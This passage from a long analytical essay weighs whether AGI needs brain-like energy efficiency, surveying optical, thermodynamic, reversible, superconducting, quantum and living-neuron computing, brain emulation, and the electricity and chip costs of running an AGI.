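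The chip saves energy because the light does the multiplications as it passes through. Multiplying a list of N numbers by an N × N matrix takes N² multiplications, but the chip uses energy mainly to convert the N inputs and N outputs. When N doubles, the work quadruples but the conversion energy only doubles. Using light also avoids charging long wires, which uses much of a GPU's energy. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) notes that light has no great advantage in raw speed, because in a silicon channel it travels at 0.3 to 0.5 times its speed in a vacuum, about as fast as a signal in a good electrical line.

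*Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* (Dumé, 2025) describes the most complete optical processor so far, built by the company Lightmatter. It ran standard image, language and game-playing networks with accuracy close to that of electronic chips. It performs 65.5 × 10^12 16-bit operations a second on 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light, or about 0.8 × 10^12 operations per joule. An H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12 per joule and Blackwell 2.2 × 10^12. The title's claim of equal performance refers to speed and accuracy, and the optical chip was less energy-efficient.

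Other optical processors have better efficiency figures, but those figures cover less. *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (2026) gives 160 × 10^12 operations per joule for the Taichi processor, counting only the chip itself. Lightelligence's PACE processor performs 4.2 × 10^12 operations per joule excluding its laser's energy use and 2.4 × 10^12 including it, and its inputs are single bits.

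| Device | Precision | Operations per joule (× 10^12) | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 16-bit | 2.2 | Whole accelerator at peak speed |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 4-bit | 9 | Whole accelerator at peak speed |
| IBM and Micron flash device | 8-bit inputs, about 3-bit weights | 4.2 | Matrix multiplication only |
| Digital in-memory chip | 8-bit | 63 | Multiplication, without reloading weights |
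| Lightmatter processor | 16-bit, with shared exponents | 0.8 | Processor and its light, without laser losses |
| PACE | 1-bit inputs | 2.4 | Processor and laser |

Converting signals between analog and digital form holds optical chips back. In the model that Zhu and colleagues use, a converter's power is proportional to 2^b × f, where b is the number of bits and f the sampling rate, so going from 4 bits to 8 at the same sampling rate multiplies the power by 16. They simulated three families of optical processor, including the lasers, converters and memory. In the two older families, the surrounding electronics used most of the energy. A newer design, which reuses each converted signal many times, was more energy-efficient than Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, but only in simulation.

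Language models are also difficult to run on these devices because their attention step multiplies two matrices that both change with every input. In one common type of optical processor, a computer must work out new settings for each matrix. This takes about 1.5 milliseconds for a 12 × 12 matrix, while light crosses the chip in less than a ten-billionth of a second. Flash cells have a similar problem because they take much longer to write than to read.

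Size is another disadvantage, because optical parts cannot be made much smaller than the wavelength of light. Each of Lightmatter's four computing cores handles a 128 × 128 matrix and covers about 350 square millimetres, nearly half the area of a large GPU.

Lightmatter has since put most of its effort into using light to connect chips. Its Passage M1000, announced in 2025, moves 114 trillion bits a second. This focus fits the 1.25 example. If most of the energy goes into moving data, improving the connections can save more than improving the multiplier. Optical multiplication may still be useful where data already arrives as light, such as in imaging, because it doesn't first have to be converted from electrical signals.

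### Computing with heat noise

Heat makes atoms move randomly, and ordinary chips switch at energies far above this thermal noise so that it doesn't flip their bits. Thermodynamic chips run some circuits close to the noise level and use the random flips. Their basic part is the probabilistic bit, or p-bit, which keeps switching at random between two states. Neighbouring p-bits influence each other through adjustable weights, which make some patterns of bits more likely than others. After enough updates, reading the bits gives a random sample from the distribution the weights describe. Image generators and language models choose their outputs partly at random, and a digital chip must use energy to compute that randomness.

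The largest predicted reductions in heat come from simulations. Quanta Magazine's *Thermodynamic Computers Go With the (Energy) Flow* reports that Stephen Whitelam, a physicist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, simulated a circuit that turns random static back into a picture of a face. By a rough comparison, the circuit would give off 100 billion times less heat than a digital neural network doing the same task. In another simulation, reported by Berkeley's Molecular Foundry (2026), Whitelam and Corneel Casert trained a network of noisy units to recognise 93% of handwritten digits. Whitelam compares the designs so far with the small neural networks of around 1990.

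Existing machines are more modest. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (Aadit, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that links 18 field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that engineers can rewire after manufacture, to find low-energy states of magnetic materials called spin glasses. A smaller machine with six FPGAs made 2.5 × 10^12 updates a second on at most 180 watts, or about 7 × 10^-11 joules per update for the whole platform. Both machines got their randomness from digital number generators, not from heat, so neither tests whether using thermal noise saves energy. They do show that a p-bit computer can scale across many chips while the weights stay beside the circuits that use them.

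Two start-ups are building chips specifically for this purpose. Normal Computing's first prototype was a circuit board with eight electrical resonators that could invert a matrix, but its natural noise was too weak, so the team had to add more, which used energy. The company's chip CN101 worked when first tested in August 2025. The British research agency ARIA helps fund the project. Its *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) gives a thousandfold gain as the target and says it is still unclear how far the method scales.

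The other start-up, Extropic, has published more detail. Amico, Jelinčič and colleagues (2026), in *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs*, estimate from circuit simulations that one p-bit on the company's Z1 chip uses 7.1 femtojoules (7.1 × 10^-15 joules) per update, more than two million times the Landauer limit. Reading a p-bit from outside the chip takes about 240 times as much energy as updating it, and rewriting its weights and settings takes more than 20,000 times as much. For a test problem with 250 rounds of updates, their energy estimate was 9.8 times higher than the company's earlier one, even though they assumed a better interface than the chip has. Updates account for a little over half of the new total. The efficiency gain therefore grows with the amount of sampling between readings, and a program that reads its results often would lose most of it.

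Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) estimates over 100 times an H100's efficiency on models similar to transformers. These models use 4-bit weights and connect each output to only four inputs, and an FPGA does the steps that Z1 cannot. The estimate therefore depends on a different kind of model as well as a different chip, and buyers will care whether that model is as capable as the one they already run.

The main obstacle for Z1 is software, above all the lack of a demonstration that sparse, noisy models can do what large dense ones do. Manufacturing is a smaller obstacle because Z1 uses standard transistors on an older production process. In July 2026, Extropic (2026) announced a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million to make its chips in America.

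### Reversible circuits

An ordinary circuit charges a wire from a supply at full voltage and later dumps the charge to ground. All of the energy, C × V² for a wire of capacitance C at voltage V, turns into heat. A circuit can instead raise the voltage gradually and then let the charge flow back into the supply. The loss in each cycle falls to about:

2 × (RC / T) × C × V²

R is the circuit's resistance and T is the time the voltage takes to rise. If the voltage takes ten times as long to rise, the circuit loses a tenth as much energy. Engineers call this adiabatic charging, and ordinary transistors can do it.

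To go below the Landauer limit, the computer must also avoid erasing information. It keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and runs the calculation backwards to return its memory to the starting state. This roughly doubles the number of steps and takes extra memory. Forethought gives no figure for how far reversible machines could exceed its ceiling.

Running chips slowly is expensive. An H100 sold for about $30,000 and uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years. If a chip ran ten times slower to save 90% of its energy, the owner would need ten of them to do the same work, spending an extra $270,000 on hardware to save $2,700 on power. Reversible computing makes commercial sense only if chips become very cheap compared with energy, or if heat is what stops designers from packing in more circuits. The second condition is plausible. A chip that gave off little heat could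 have many layers of transistors, which would ease one of the limits behind Dettmers's 2020 argument.

Leakage also limits the saving, because a slower cycle gives the transistors more time to leak. Below a certain speed, the circuit wastes more energy through leakage than it saves. Saving much more would require a switch that leaks far less than a silicon transistor at room temperature, and a power supply that can recover nearly all the charge it delivers.

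### Very cold circuits

Cooling reduces leakage directly. The voltage a transistor needs to cut its current tenfold is proportional to temperature, so it falls from 60 millivolts at 300 kelvin to about 15 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Designers could then lower the supply voltage, and halving it from 0.7 to 0.35 volts would cut the energy each switching operation uses fourfold. But even a perfect refrigerator needs (300 − 77) / 77 = 2.9 joules to remove each joule of heat at 77 kelvin, so the total energy is 3.9 times what the chip uses, which cancels nearly all of the gain. At 0.2 volts the net gain would be about threefold with a perfect refrigerator and smaller with a real one.

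Superconductors, which carry current with no resistance below a critical temperature, offer more. For the metals that chipmakers use, that temperature is usually a few degrees above absolute zero. Their switch is the Josephson junction, two superconductors separated by a very thin barrier. Each time a standard junction switches, it uses roughly its critical current times the flux quantum, or 10^-4 amperes × 2 × 10^-15 webers = 2 × 10^-19 joules. Cooling the junction to 4 kelvin with an ideal refrigerator raises the total to about 1.5 × 10^-17 joules, about the same as charging the short wire attached to a transistor today. Superconductors save more energy over distance, because a superconducting line carries a pulse with almost no loss, while sending one bit across a silicon chip takes about 6 × 10^-13 joules.

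Christopher Ayala and colleagues at Yokohama National University built a small superconducting processor called MANA, described in 2021. It works on 4-bit numbers and has more than 20,000 Josephson junctions, which switch gradually, or adiabatically. They estimated that such circuits would use about 80 times less energy than 7-nanometre silicon, including cooling, but they compared only logic circuits, not complete computers. A superconducting AI machine would also need to store its weights. Josephson junctions are much larger than transistors, superconducting memories hold very little, and fetching weights from warm memory would use much of the energy that the cold logic saves.

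Cold machines also cannot get around the Landauer limit. Erasing a bit at 4 kelvin takes 1/75 as much energy as at 300 kelvin, but even an ideal refrigerator multiplies the energy needed by 75, which brings the total back to the room-temperature limit.

### Quantum computers

A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. A group of n qubits is described by 2^n numbers called amplitudes, one for each possible string of n bits. A quantum program changes the amplitudes so that those of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers reinforce each other. Programmers know how to do this for certain problems whose structure allows it, including factoring large numbers and simulating molecules, and the speed-up on these problems can be enormous.

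A neural network mostly multiplies lists of numbers by large tables of learned weights. These tables have no known structure that a quantum program could exploit, so the program must first load them, which takes about as many steps as there are weights. Reading out the result is also slow. Ten qubits have 1,024 amplitudes, which can represent a list of 1,024 numbers, but measuring the qubits yields only ten bits. Recovering the list with 8-bit precision would require repeating the calculation about 65,000 (256²) times. Quantum operations are also linear, so a quantum program needs extra work to perform the nonlinear step that follows each multiplication in a neural network. A quantum computer can therefore be far slower than a GPU at running a chatbot, even if it factors numbers a trillion times faster.

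Dettmers made his 2035 date conditional on the overhead of error correction growing more slowly than exponentially. Later evidence favours that condition. In December 2024, Google announced that errors on its 105-qubit Willow chip fell by a factor of about 2.1 each time it enlarged the grid of qubits protecting one reliable qubit, from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 to 7 × 7. The error rate falls exponentially as the grid widens, while the number of qubits grows only with the square of the width. If the trend continued, an error rate of one in ten billion per cycle would require a grid about 51 qubits wide, or roughly 5,000 physical qubits for each reliable one.

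Willow's error-correction cycle takes about a microsecond. An operation on reliable qubits typically needs about as many cycles as the grid is wide, so it takes around 50 microseconds. A 1,000-watt AI chip does 5 × 10^11 FLOP in that time. In 2025, IBM published a plan for a machine in 2029 with 200 reliable qubits that can run 100 million operations. The same AI chip does 100 million FLOP in a hundred-millionth of a second.

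Whether quantum computers will be faster than classical ones by 2035 depends on the task. Google claimed in 2024 that its Willow chip took five minutes to complete a benchmark designed to favour quantum computers, and that a supercomputer would need 10^25 years. Dettmers's scenario requires a quantum computer that runs AI faster than GPUs do. He thought that even such a machine might produce excellent language processing but not AGI, because images and video require far more input data than text. Conventional chips have since made excellent language processing possible.

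### What each route would need

None of these machines depends on an undiscovered law of nature. Ohm's law, interference, thermal noise, superconductivity and quantum mechanics are all in textbooks. Ionic computing comes closest to needing new science, because it lacks a good theory of how known particles move through complicated materials.

For four of the routes, the obstacle is a lack of suitable devices. Ionic computing needs components that factories can make by the billion, and superconducting computing needs dense memory that works at very low temperatures. Reversible computing can start with ordinary transistors but needs a switch with less leakage to reach very large gains. Quantum computing needs thousands of good qubits to make each reliable one. It also needs an algorithm that reduces the computation neural networks require, which better hardware would not supply.

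Flash-based in-memory chips, neuromorphic chips, optical links and multipliers, and p-bit chips mainly need engineering, software and money. Their makers already use standard silicon factories, so most of these products are arguably conventional chips with unusual circuits. But their gains on complete working processors range from less than onefold, for Lightmatter's device against a GPU, to about fivefold, for NorthPole on image tasks. The hundredfold and thousandfold figures are estimates or targets.

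Premise 5 is therefore false if "new physics" means new laws. If it means new devices, whether the premise is true depends on the size of the gap. Designs like these could close a fivefold gap, though ordinary chips may close it without them. Nobody has shown a complete non-living machine that would close a thousandfold gap, and even the optimistic estimates for Z1 and MANA fall short of closing a millionfold gap by a factor of about 10,000.

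## Computing with living neurons and copying the brain

Because no non-living machine is close to a thousandfold gain, premise 5 depends heavily on biology. Engineers could compute with living neurons, or work out what a brain does and copy it onto another machine.

### Neurons on an electrode array

The Australian start-up Cortical Labs sells the CL1, a box that keeps human neurons alive on a chip and connects them to a computer. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, describes how technicians prepare the cells. They turn stem cells into neurons over 30 to 40 days and freeze them. After thawing the neurons, they place up to 200,000 on a coated chip with 60 electrodes, where the cells grow connections to one another. The culture matures for another 60 days before use.

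The electrodes carry signals both ways. A pulse of one or two millionths of an ampere makes nearby neurons fire, and when neurons fire by themselves, the electrodes detect the change in voltage. Software turns the input into a pattern of pulses, for instance a faster rhythm for a stronger signal, and turns the neurons' response into an output, often by counting the spikes in different parts of the chip.

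*A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) describes two ways to get useful work out of a culture. In reservoir computing, the living network turns each input into a complicated pattern of activity, and researchers train an ordinary program, not the cells, to read the answer from that pattern. In closed-loop learning, the cells' responses change what happens next, and researchers send feedback pulses meant to change the synapses. Closed-loop work is more than two decades old. Earlier cultures steered a simulated animal and controlled the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft, according to the review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*.

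### From Pong to pole balancing

In the best-known experiment, a culture of neurons controlled the paddle in a simplified version of the arcade game Pong. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, called their system DishBrain. Each array held cells from human stem cells or mouse embryos, about a million of them according to *Playing Brains*. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position, and activity in two other regions moved the paddle up or down. The cells received a brief, regular burst of pulses after a hit and four seconds of random pulses after a miss. The design relied on the free energy principle, a theory that self-organising systems act to make their inputs more predictable. If neurons do this, they should come to avoid misses, because misses bring random pulses.

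In 399 sessions, rallies got longer after the first five minutes when living cells received the full game signals. Three controls did not improve: chips without cells, cultures that moved the paddle with no information about the ball, and a simulated paddle driven by random noise. In a follow-up experiment, cultures that could sense the ball but got no feedback after a miss did not improve either, so the feedback mattered. But performance did not rise significantly from day to day over three days. The "sentience" in the title means only that the cells respond to sensory input and adapt. Kagan and colleagues suggest that general intelligence made from living neurons could in theory arrive before AGI, because biology is so efficient.

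In 2023 Hongwei Cai, Feng Guo and colleagues used a brain organoid as a reservoir. They converted recordings of eight Japanese speakers' vowels into pulses. After training, a program that read the organoid's activity identified the speaker about 78% of the time.

UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) reports a harder test, in which mouse organoids had to keep a virtual pole upright on a moving cart. When an organoid's average performance over the last five attempts was no better than over the last 20, a reinforcement-learning program chose which neurons to stimulate. Organoids trained this way reached the winning threshold 46% of the time, compared with 4.5% for organoids that received random training signals. After a 45-minute rest, the trained organoids' performance had returned to its starting level.

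Zhou and colleagues ran the largest search for good training conditions. Their cultures steered an agent through a 6 × 6 grid towards food, guided by a signal with three values, roughly left, ahead and right. The team tested 1,296 combinations of pulse settings on 26 cultures over about 4,000 hours and found 12 that produced consistent learning. With the best settings, the cells chose the correct move 39% of the time in the first episode and 53% in the fifth (guessing would give 33%). Because the team chose these settings for their high scores, luck probably inflates the improvement. The cultures still beat a small artificial network given the same number of practice moves, and the network needed at least four times as many episodes to catch up.

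A Dresden team used a CL1 to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, report 95.6% accuracy in the best session. A program trained to read the cells' responses had reached 91.9% before feedback began, so the cells' learning added less than four percentage points. With four digits instead of two, accuracy fell to 50.6%, about twice what guessing would give.

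| Experiment | Neurons | Neurons in a human brain, as a multiple | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kagan and colleagues | About 1 million | 86,000 | Pong |
| UC Santa Cruz | Up to several million | Tens of thousands | Balancing a virtual pole |
| Zhou and colleagues | Up to 200,000 | 430,000 | Finding food on a grid |
| Schottlender and colleagues | About 800,000 | 110,000 | Telling 0 from 1 |

The number of cells does not explain why the tasks are so simple. An adult fruit fly can fly, find food and court a mate with about 140,000 neurons, which may be fewer than any culture in the table has. Unlike the cells in a dish, the fly's neurons have an inherited wiring plan and a body.

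### What it costs to keep the cells alive

Zhou and colleagues measured the power use of 67 CL1 units over two days. The median was 22.7 watts, slightly more than a human brain uses. That powers the electronics and the pumps, gas mixing, temperature control and filtration that keep the cells alive, according to The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons*.

The neurons account for almost none of the unit's power use. If each uses as much energy as a neuron in a brain, all 800,000 need about 0.2 milliwatts, less than a hundred-thousandth of the total. Matching the brain's neuron count would take about 107,000 CL1 units and 2.4 megawatts. Some of that overhead would shrink at scale, because a larger tank of cells could share pumps and heaters. A brain also needs a body to keep it alive, but a resting human body, including the brain, uses only about 100 watts.

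Each session of the Dresden experiment covered 1,000 digits in about three hours, or 10.8 seconds and about 245 joules per digit at the median power. An AI chip that performs 10^13 FLOP per joule uses about 10^-4 joules to sort a colour photograph into one of 1,000 categories with the EfficientNet-B2 program. The living computer used more than two million times as much energy for a far easier job. The cells alone would have used about 20 times as much as the chip. Feedback and pauses took up much of each session, so these figures describe today's procedure and not the best that neurons could do.

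The Swiss company FinalSpark, which offers remote access to 16 brain organoids, says its processors use about a million times less energy than digital chips. Schottlender and colleagues cite the same figure for a whole human brain compared with a supercomputer. A dish of neurons has that advantage only if it can do a proportionate share of a brain's work, which no experiment has shown. When Cortical Labs and its partners unveiled a 20-unit rack in Singapore in August 2026, The Next Web found no benchmark or figure for work done per watt in the announcement. Zhou and colleagues argue that FLOP per watt is the wrong measure for living cells because nobody knows which operations they perform.

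### Why living computers are hard to scale

A CL1 can keep its neurons alive for up to six months, and growing them takes about three. When a culture dies, whatever it learned is lost. Developers can copy a trained AI model onto many chips, but nobody can read the strengths of all the synapses in one dish and reproduce them in another, so each culture needs its own training.

That training is crude. The standard method for artificial networks calculates how every weight should change to reduce the error, but with a culture, researchers can only send pulses and see whether the synapses happen to change in a useful direction. David Haussler, one of the leaders of the pole-balancing study, thinks longer-lasting learning will probably need more sophisticated organoids, perhaps with several brain regions. He says his group wants to treat neurological disease and is not trying to replace computers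 with organoids, because doing so would raise serious ethical issues, especially with human organoids.

Getting information in and out is another bottleneck. The CL1 has 60 usable electrodes for 800,000 neurons, about one for every 13,000. The Dresden team shrank each digit from 784 pixels to 16 to fit 16 input electrodes.

Results also vary from culture to culture and from week to week. Schottlender and colleagues used only one culture. Their best accuracy fell from 95.6% to 83.3% when they included electrodes whose signals had drifted. Later, activity became concentrated in one part of the chip, and performance dropped even after they adjusted the settings. More encouragingly, Zhou and colleagues found that settings chosen on some cultures also produced learning in others.

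Cortical Labs is building more units despite these problems. It has 120 in Melbourne and plans about 1,000 in Singapore, according to Information Age's *This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells*. If engineers could join all 1,000 into one network, it would contain about 800 million neurons, less than 1% as many as a human brain.

### Mapping a brain's wiring

Copying a brain onto a machine requires knowledge of the brain but no living neurons. The usual starting point is a connectome, a map of every neuron in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. AI programs then trace the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct the errors.

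The largest finished maps come from the adult fruit fly. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes fully checked connectomes of a female fly's brain and a male fly's whole central nervous system. Maps of mammal brains cover only fragments. The largest from a mouse covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest from a human also covers about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. It contains some 16,000 cells, of which people had fully checked 104 when it was released.

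The cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion and a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. The main expense is having people check the traced neurons. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report that puts the cost for a whole mouse brain at $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human checking. Better AI tracing could reduce the cost of checking, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a total of about $1 per neuron by 2030. A human connectome would then cost on the order of $100 billion. Imaging it within a decade at current speeds would also take about 30,000 electron microscopes.

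A brain's wiring map does not show how its parts behave. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* therefore splits the task into scanning a brain and turning the scan into a working model, which it calls functionalization. Electron microscope images contain little about which receptors a synapse has or how strongly it acts. Recordings from living brains could supply this information, but nobody has recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal. In mammals, light scatters too much in deep tissue for current microscopes to record spikes from that many neurons.

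The 2025 report updates the 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom and proposes a way around this obstacle. Researchers would record brain activity and map wiring in the same worms, fish and flies, learn from them how structure determines function, and apply the rules to larger brains that they can map but not fully record. Other teams would make mapping mammalian brains affordable. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away".

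### Why a copy needs more computing power

An emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal workings as well as its outputs. Premise 1 is true for an emulation almost by definition, because a machine that skipped the brain's computation would not be a copy. An emulation also needs extra computation wherever neurons and chips work differently.

In the closest attempt so far at copying a human brain, Wenlian Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simple model neurons with 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. The program ran 65 to 119 times slower than a living brain. If each GPU drew 300 watts, simulating one second of activity took 270 to 500 million joules, 14 to 25 million times the 20 joules a brain uses.

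This is still about 300,000 times smaller than the corrected gap from Stiefel and Coggan. Simpler neurons can therefore save far more than the factor of 1,000 that the pair allowed, though perhaps by leaving out something that matters. Lu's team fitted its model to brain scans, and the model reproduced some of the activity in them, but that does not show that it can think.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* identifies memory capacity and the links between chips, rather than arithmetic, as the main bottlenecks at this scale. It estimates that a simple emulation takes 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron. A human brain would therefore need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, which would fill the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra accelerators. At 1,000 watts each, they would draw 4.5 to 9 megawatts. An industrial country could easily supply that much to one machine, but running emulations on a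 brain's energy budget would still require better hardware. Emulation cannot supply that hardware, so it cannot be the breakthrough that premise 5 requires.

### Can instruments see the proteins?

Dettmers argues against the biological route, claiming that a builder would have to understand the brain protein by protein and that instruments are too bulky to fit around such tightly packed proteins.

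Expansion microscopy avoids the geometric problem by enlarging the specimen. Researchers soak preserved tissue in a gel that swells with water and pulls neighbouring molecules apart. If the tissue expands 16-fold, an ordinary light microscope that can normally separate points 300 nanometres apart can separate points about 20 nanometres apart. Mojtaba Tavakoli and colleagues used this method in 2025 to reconstruct a dense piece of mouse cortex, about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. In 2024 Jinyoung Kang and colleagues located more than 20 proteins in a single mouse specimen by staining and imaging it repeatedly, and aligned the images to within 25 to 39 nanometres.

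These results show that geometry does not rule out the measurement, but much of the practical difficulty remains. A typical protein is about 5 nanometres wide, and a brain contains thousands of kinds of protein. The tissue is also dead, so the images show where proteins are but not what they do. In living mice, researchers have sensors for a handful of the brain's signalling chemicals. Chemical analysis, however, has found 500 to 850 different peptides (small protein fragments), many of which act as signals.

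Researchers still don't know whether emulating a brain requires all this detail, and the 2025 report treats the question as one of the field's central problems. Models built from the fly connectome have correctly predicted which circuits control feeding and grooming without a map of every protein. The best evidence would come from emulating a small animal closely enough that the copy behaved like the original in new situations. Researchers could then remove one molecular detail at a time from the copy and see when it failed.

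### Better algorithms without living cells

Brain research could also weaken the case for new hardware. If neuroscientists discovered how the cortex learns, programmers could write the method as software and perhaps do each task in fewer operations on ordinary GPUs. Similarly, in the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges in particular places, and Kunihiko Fukushima used the idea in a 1980 program, a forerunner of convolutional networks. He needed only a general principle of the visual system and could work without a connectome or living neurons.

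The grid experiment gives a small hint of what research on living neurons might still find. The cultures needed at most a quarter as many episodes as the artificial network to reach the same score. However, that network had only eight units in its hidden layer, and the comparison counted practice moves, not energy or time. With up to 200 times as much practice, the artificial network reached about 75% of the maximum score.

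A method that works well in neurons may also work badly on a GPU. If the cortex is efficient because it keeps its memory in the synapses, a faithful software version would lose much of that advantage by moving data to and from memory, and engineers would want neuromorphic chips after all. Better algorithms can also come from outside neuroscience. The transformer came from work on machine translation and drew little on the study of the brain.

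## Whether a machine needs the brain's efficiency

According to Premise 3, engineers must close the efficiency gap before AGI can exist or anyone can afford to use it. But a machine that uses far more than the brain's 20 watts may still be worth running, depending on the cost of power and chips, how much computation the work takes, and how many machines the grid can power.

### The electricity bill

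Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use an electricity price of $0.07 per kilowatt-hour, which they consider generous for a commercial buyer. At that price, the electricity for a machine that draws 1,000 times the brain's power costs $1.40 an hour.

| Power, as a multiple of the brain's | Power draw | Electricity per hour | Machines per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 kilowatts | $1.40 | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 200 kilowatts | $14 | 5,000 |
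| 18,000 | 360 kilowatts | $25 | 2,800 |
| 100,000 | 2 megawatts | $140 | 500 |
| 1 million | 20 megawatts | $1,400 | 50 |

The electricity bill reaches the $25 threshold when a machine uses about 18,000 times the brain's power. The size of the gap is disputed, with estimates from thousands to millions of times, so on electricity alone a gap of a few thousand is affordable and a gap of a million is not.

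The threshold also depends on whose wage the machine has to beat. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that to undercut the world's median worker, a machine would have to charge about $1 an hour, which pays for only 700 times the brain's power. Competing with a specialist who charges $250 an hour would allow it to use 180,000 times the brain's power. An inefficient AGI would therefore take over expensive work long before cheap work.

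Byrnes once argued that nobody would mind if a machine were 10,000 times less energy-efficient than the brain, because its electricity would still cost less than the Massachusetts minimum wage of $14.25 an hour, where he lived. He had assumed a 12-watt brain and ten cents per kilowatt-hour, which comes to $12 an hour. A reader pointed out that with a 20-watt brain the machine would draw 200 kilowatts, which costs $18 an hour even at nine cents. The reader had also recently been getting quotes from a commercial data centre, whose price was nearer 40 cents, and at that rate the machine would cost $80 an hour. Byrnes cut his claim to a 1,000-fold gap, about $2 an hour, which leaves ample room for cooling and expensive electricity. The reader agreed with his larger point and thought people would build a demonstration machine even if it were a million times less efficient than a brain.

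A machine that used a million times the brain's 20 watts would draw 20 megawatts, about what the supercomputer Frontier already uses. The strong version of premise 3, that the machine could not run at all, is true only if the efficiency gap is far larger than a million.

### What the chips add

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that a company buying at scale in 2023 could rent an H100 for $2.50 an hour. With cooling and supporting equipment, the chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts on average, so electricity accounts for only ten cents of the $2.50. They put the chip's useful output at 10^15 FLOP/s, well below its peak.

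At those prices, $25 an hour rents ten H100s, which together perform 10^16 FLOP/s and draw 14 kilowatts. That is 700 times the brain's power, so including the cost of the chips lowers the affordable gap from 18,000 to 700. If performance per dollar has kept rising at Epoch AI's 49% a year, the same money now buys three or four times as much computation. That budget therefore buys ten to forty times Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computation, but the high estimates are thousands of times more than it can buy.

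Byrnes thinks even ten H100s are more than enough. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AGI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, once people have spent a few years refining the AGI's software. The card does 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s and draws about 450 watts, which costs about three cents an hour.

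Byrnes starts from the low end of Carlsmith's count of spikes arriving at synapses and allows one FLOP for each. He argues that this is still far too high because imitating a neuron is a wasteful way to do what the neuron does. In 2011, for example, a programmer needed a 3-gigahertz PC to reproduce exactly a Super Nintendo console whose own processor ran a thousand times slower. Less exact emulators had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes guesses that writing the brain's learning method directly as software would save a factor of about 100, and he treats 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound.

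Memory is the weaker part of the case. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain has learned at most 10 gigabytes of information, then raised the limit to 100 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised 9,000 books. The card's own memory could not hold 100 gigabytes, but he kept his headline odds. He also lists ways he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with brute force.

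The point in his footnote on price doesn't depend on any of this. Anyone could already rent eight linked A100 chips, the generation before the H100, for under $10 an hour, so the computation could cost ten times more than he expects without making an artificial von Neumann uneconomic.

### Five orders of magnitude

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make the most careful case that price is a barrier. They estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, and a machine that matched it would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour on 2023 hardware. Lowering that to between $2.50 and $25 an hour requires a 100,000-fold reduction.

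They expect better chips to supply one or two of the five orders of magnitude. FLOP per dollar rose about 27% a year between the A100 and the H100. If that rate lasted 15 years, FLOP per dollar would improve 38-fold. The last five years before 2043 would go to building the factories. They put the chance of at least a tenfold improvement at 98% and of at least a hundredfold improvement at 48%.

The rest has to come from needing less computation than a brain. They admit that they don't know how much AGI needs and spread their bets evenly over ten outcomes, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less to 100,000 brains or more, at 10% each. Their 16% chance that an AGI will run for under $25 an hour by 2043 comes from combining the two distributions:

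- If chips become 10 times cheaper to compute with (50%), AGI gets under $25 only if it needs 10^16 FLOP/s or less (10%). That contributes 5 percentage points.
- If chips become 100 times cheaper (40%), it can need up to 10^17 (20%), which contributes 8 points.
- Improvements of a thousandfold or more (8% in all) contribute about 2.6 points.

The 16% total is very sensitive to the edges of the boxes. Several combinations come to exactly $25 an hour, and counting them as successes instead of failures would raise the total to about 25%.

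They consider energy a harder problem than chip prices, because factories can get cheaper in many ways, while transistor physics limits energy efficiency. A machine that needed 10^21 FLOP/s would take about a million H100s. With cooling, it would draw more than a gigawatt and cost $100,000 an hour in electricity alone. A hundred million such machines at one gigawatt each would draw 10^17 watts, about as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and their waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable.

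These figures all scale with the estimate of the brain's computing power. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, one H100 would be enough for each machine and would use ten cents of electricity an hour. A hundred million such machines would use 140 gigawatts, about 12% of American generating capacity.

### Why they do not expect a hardware breakthrough

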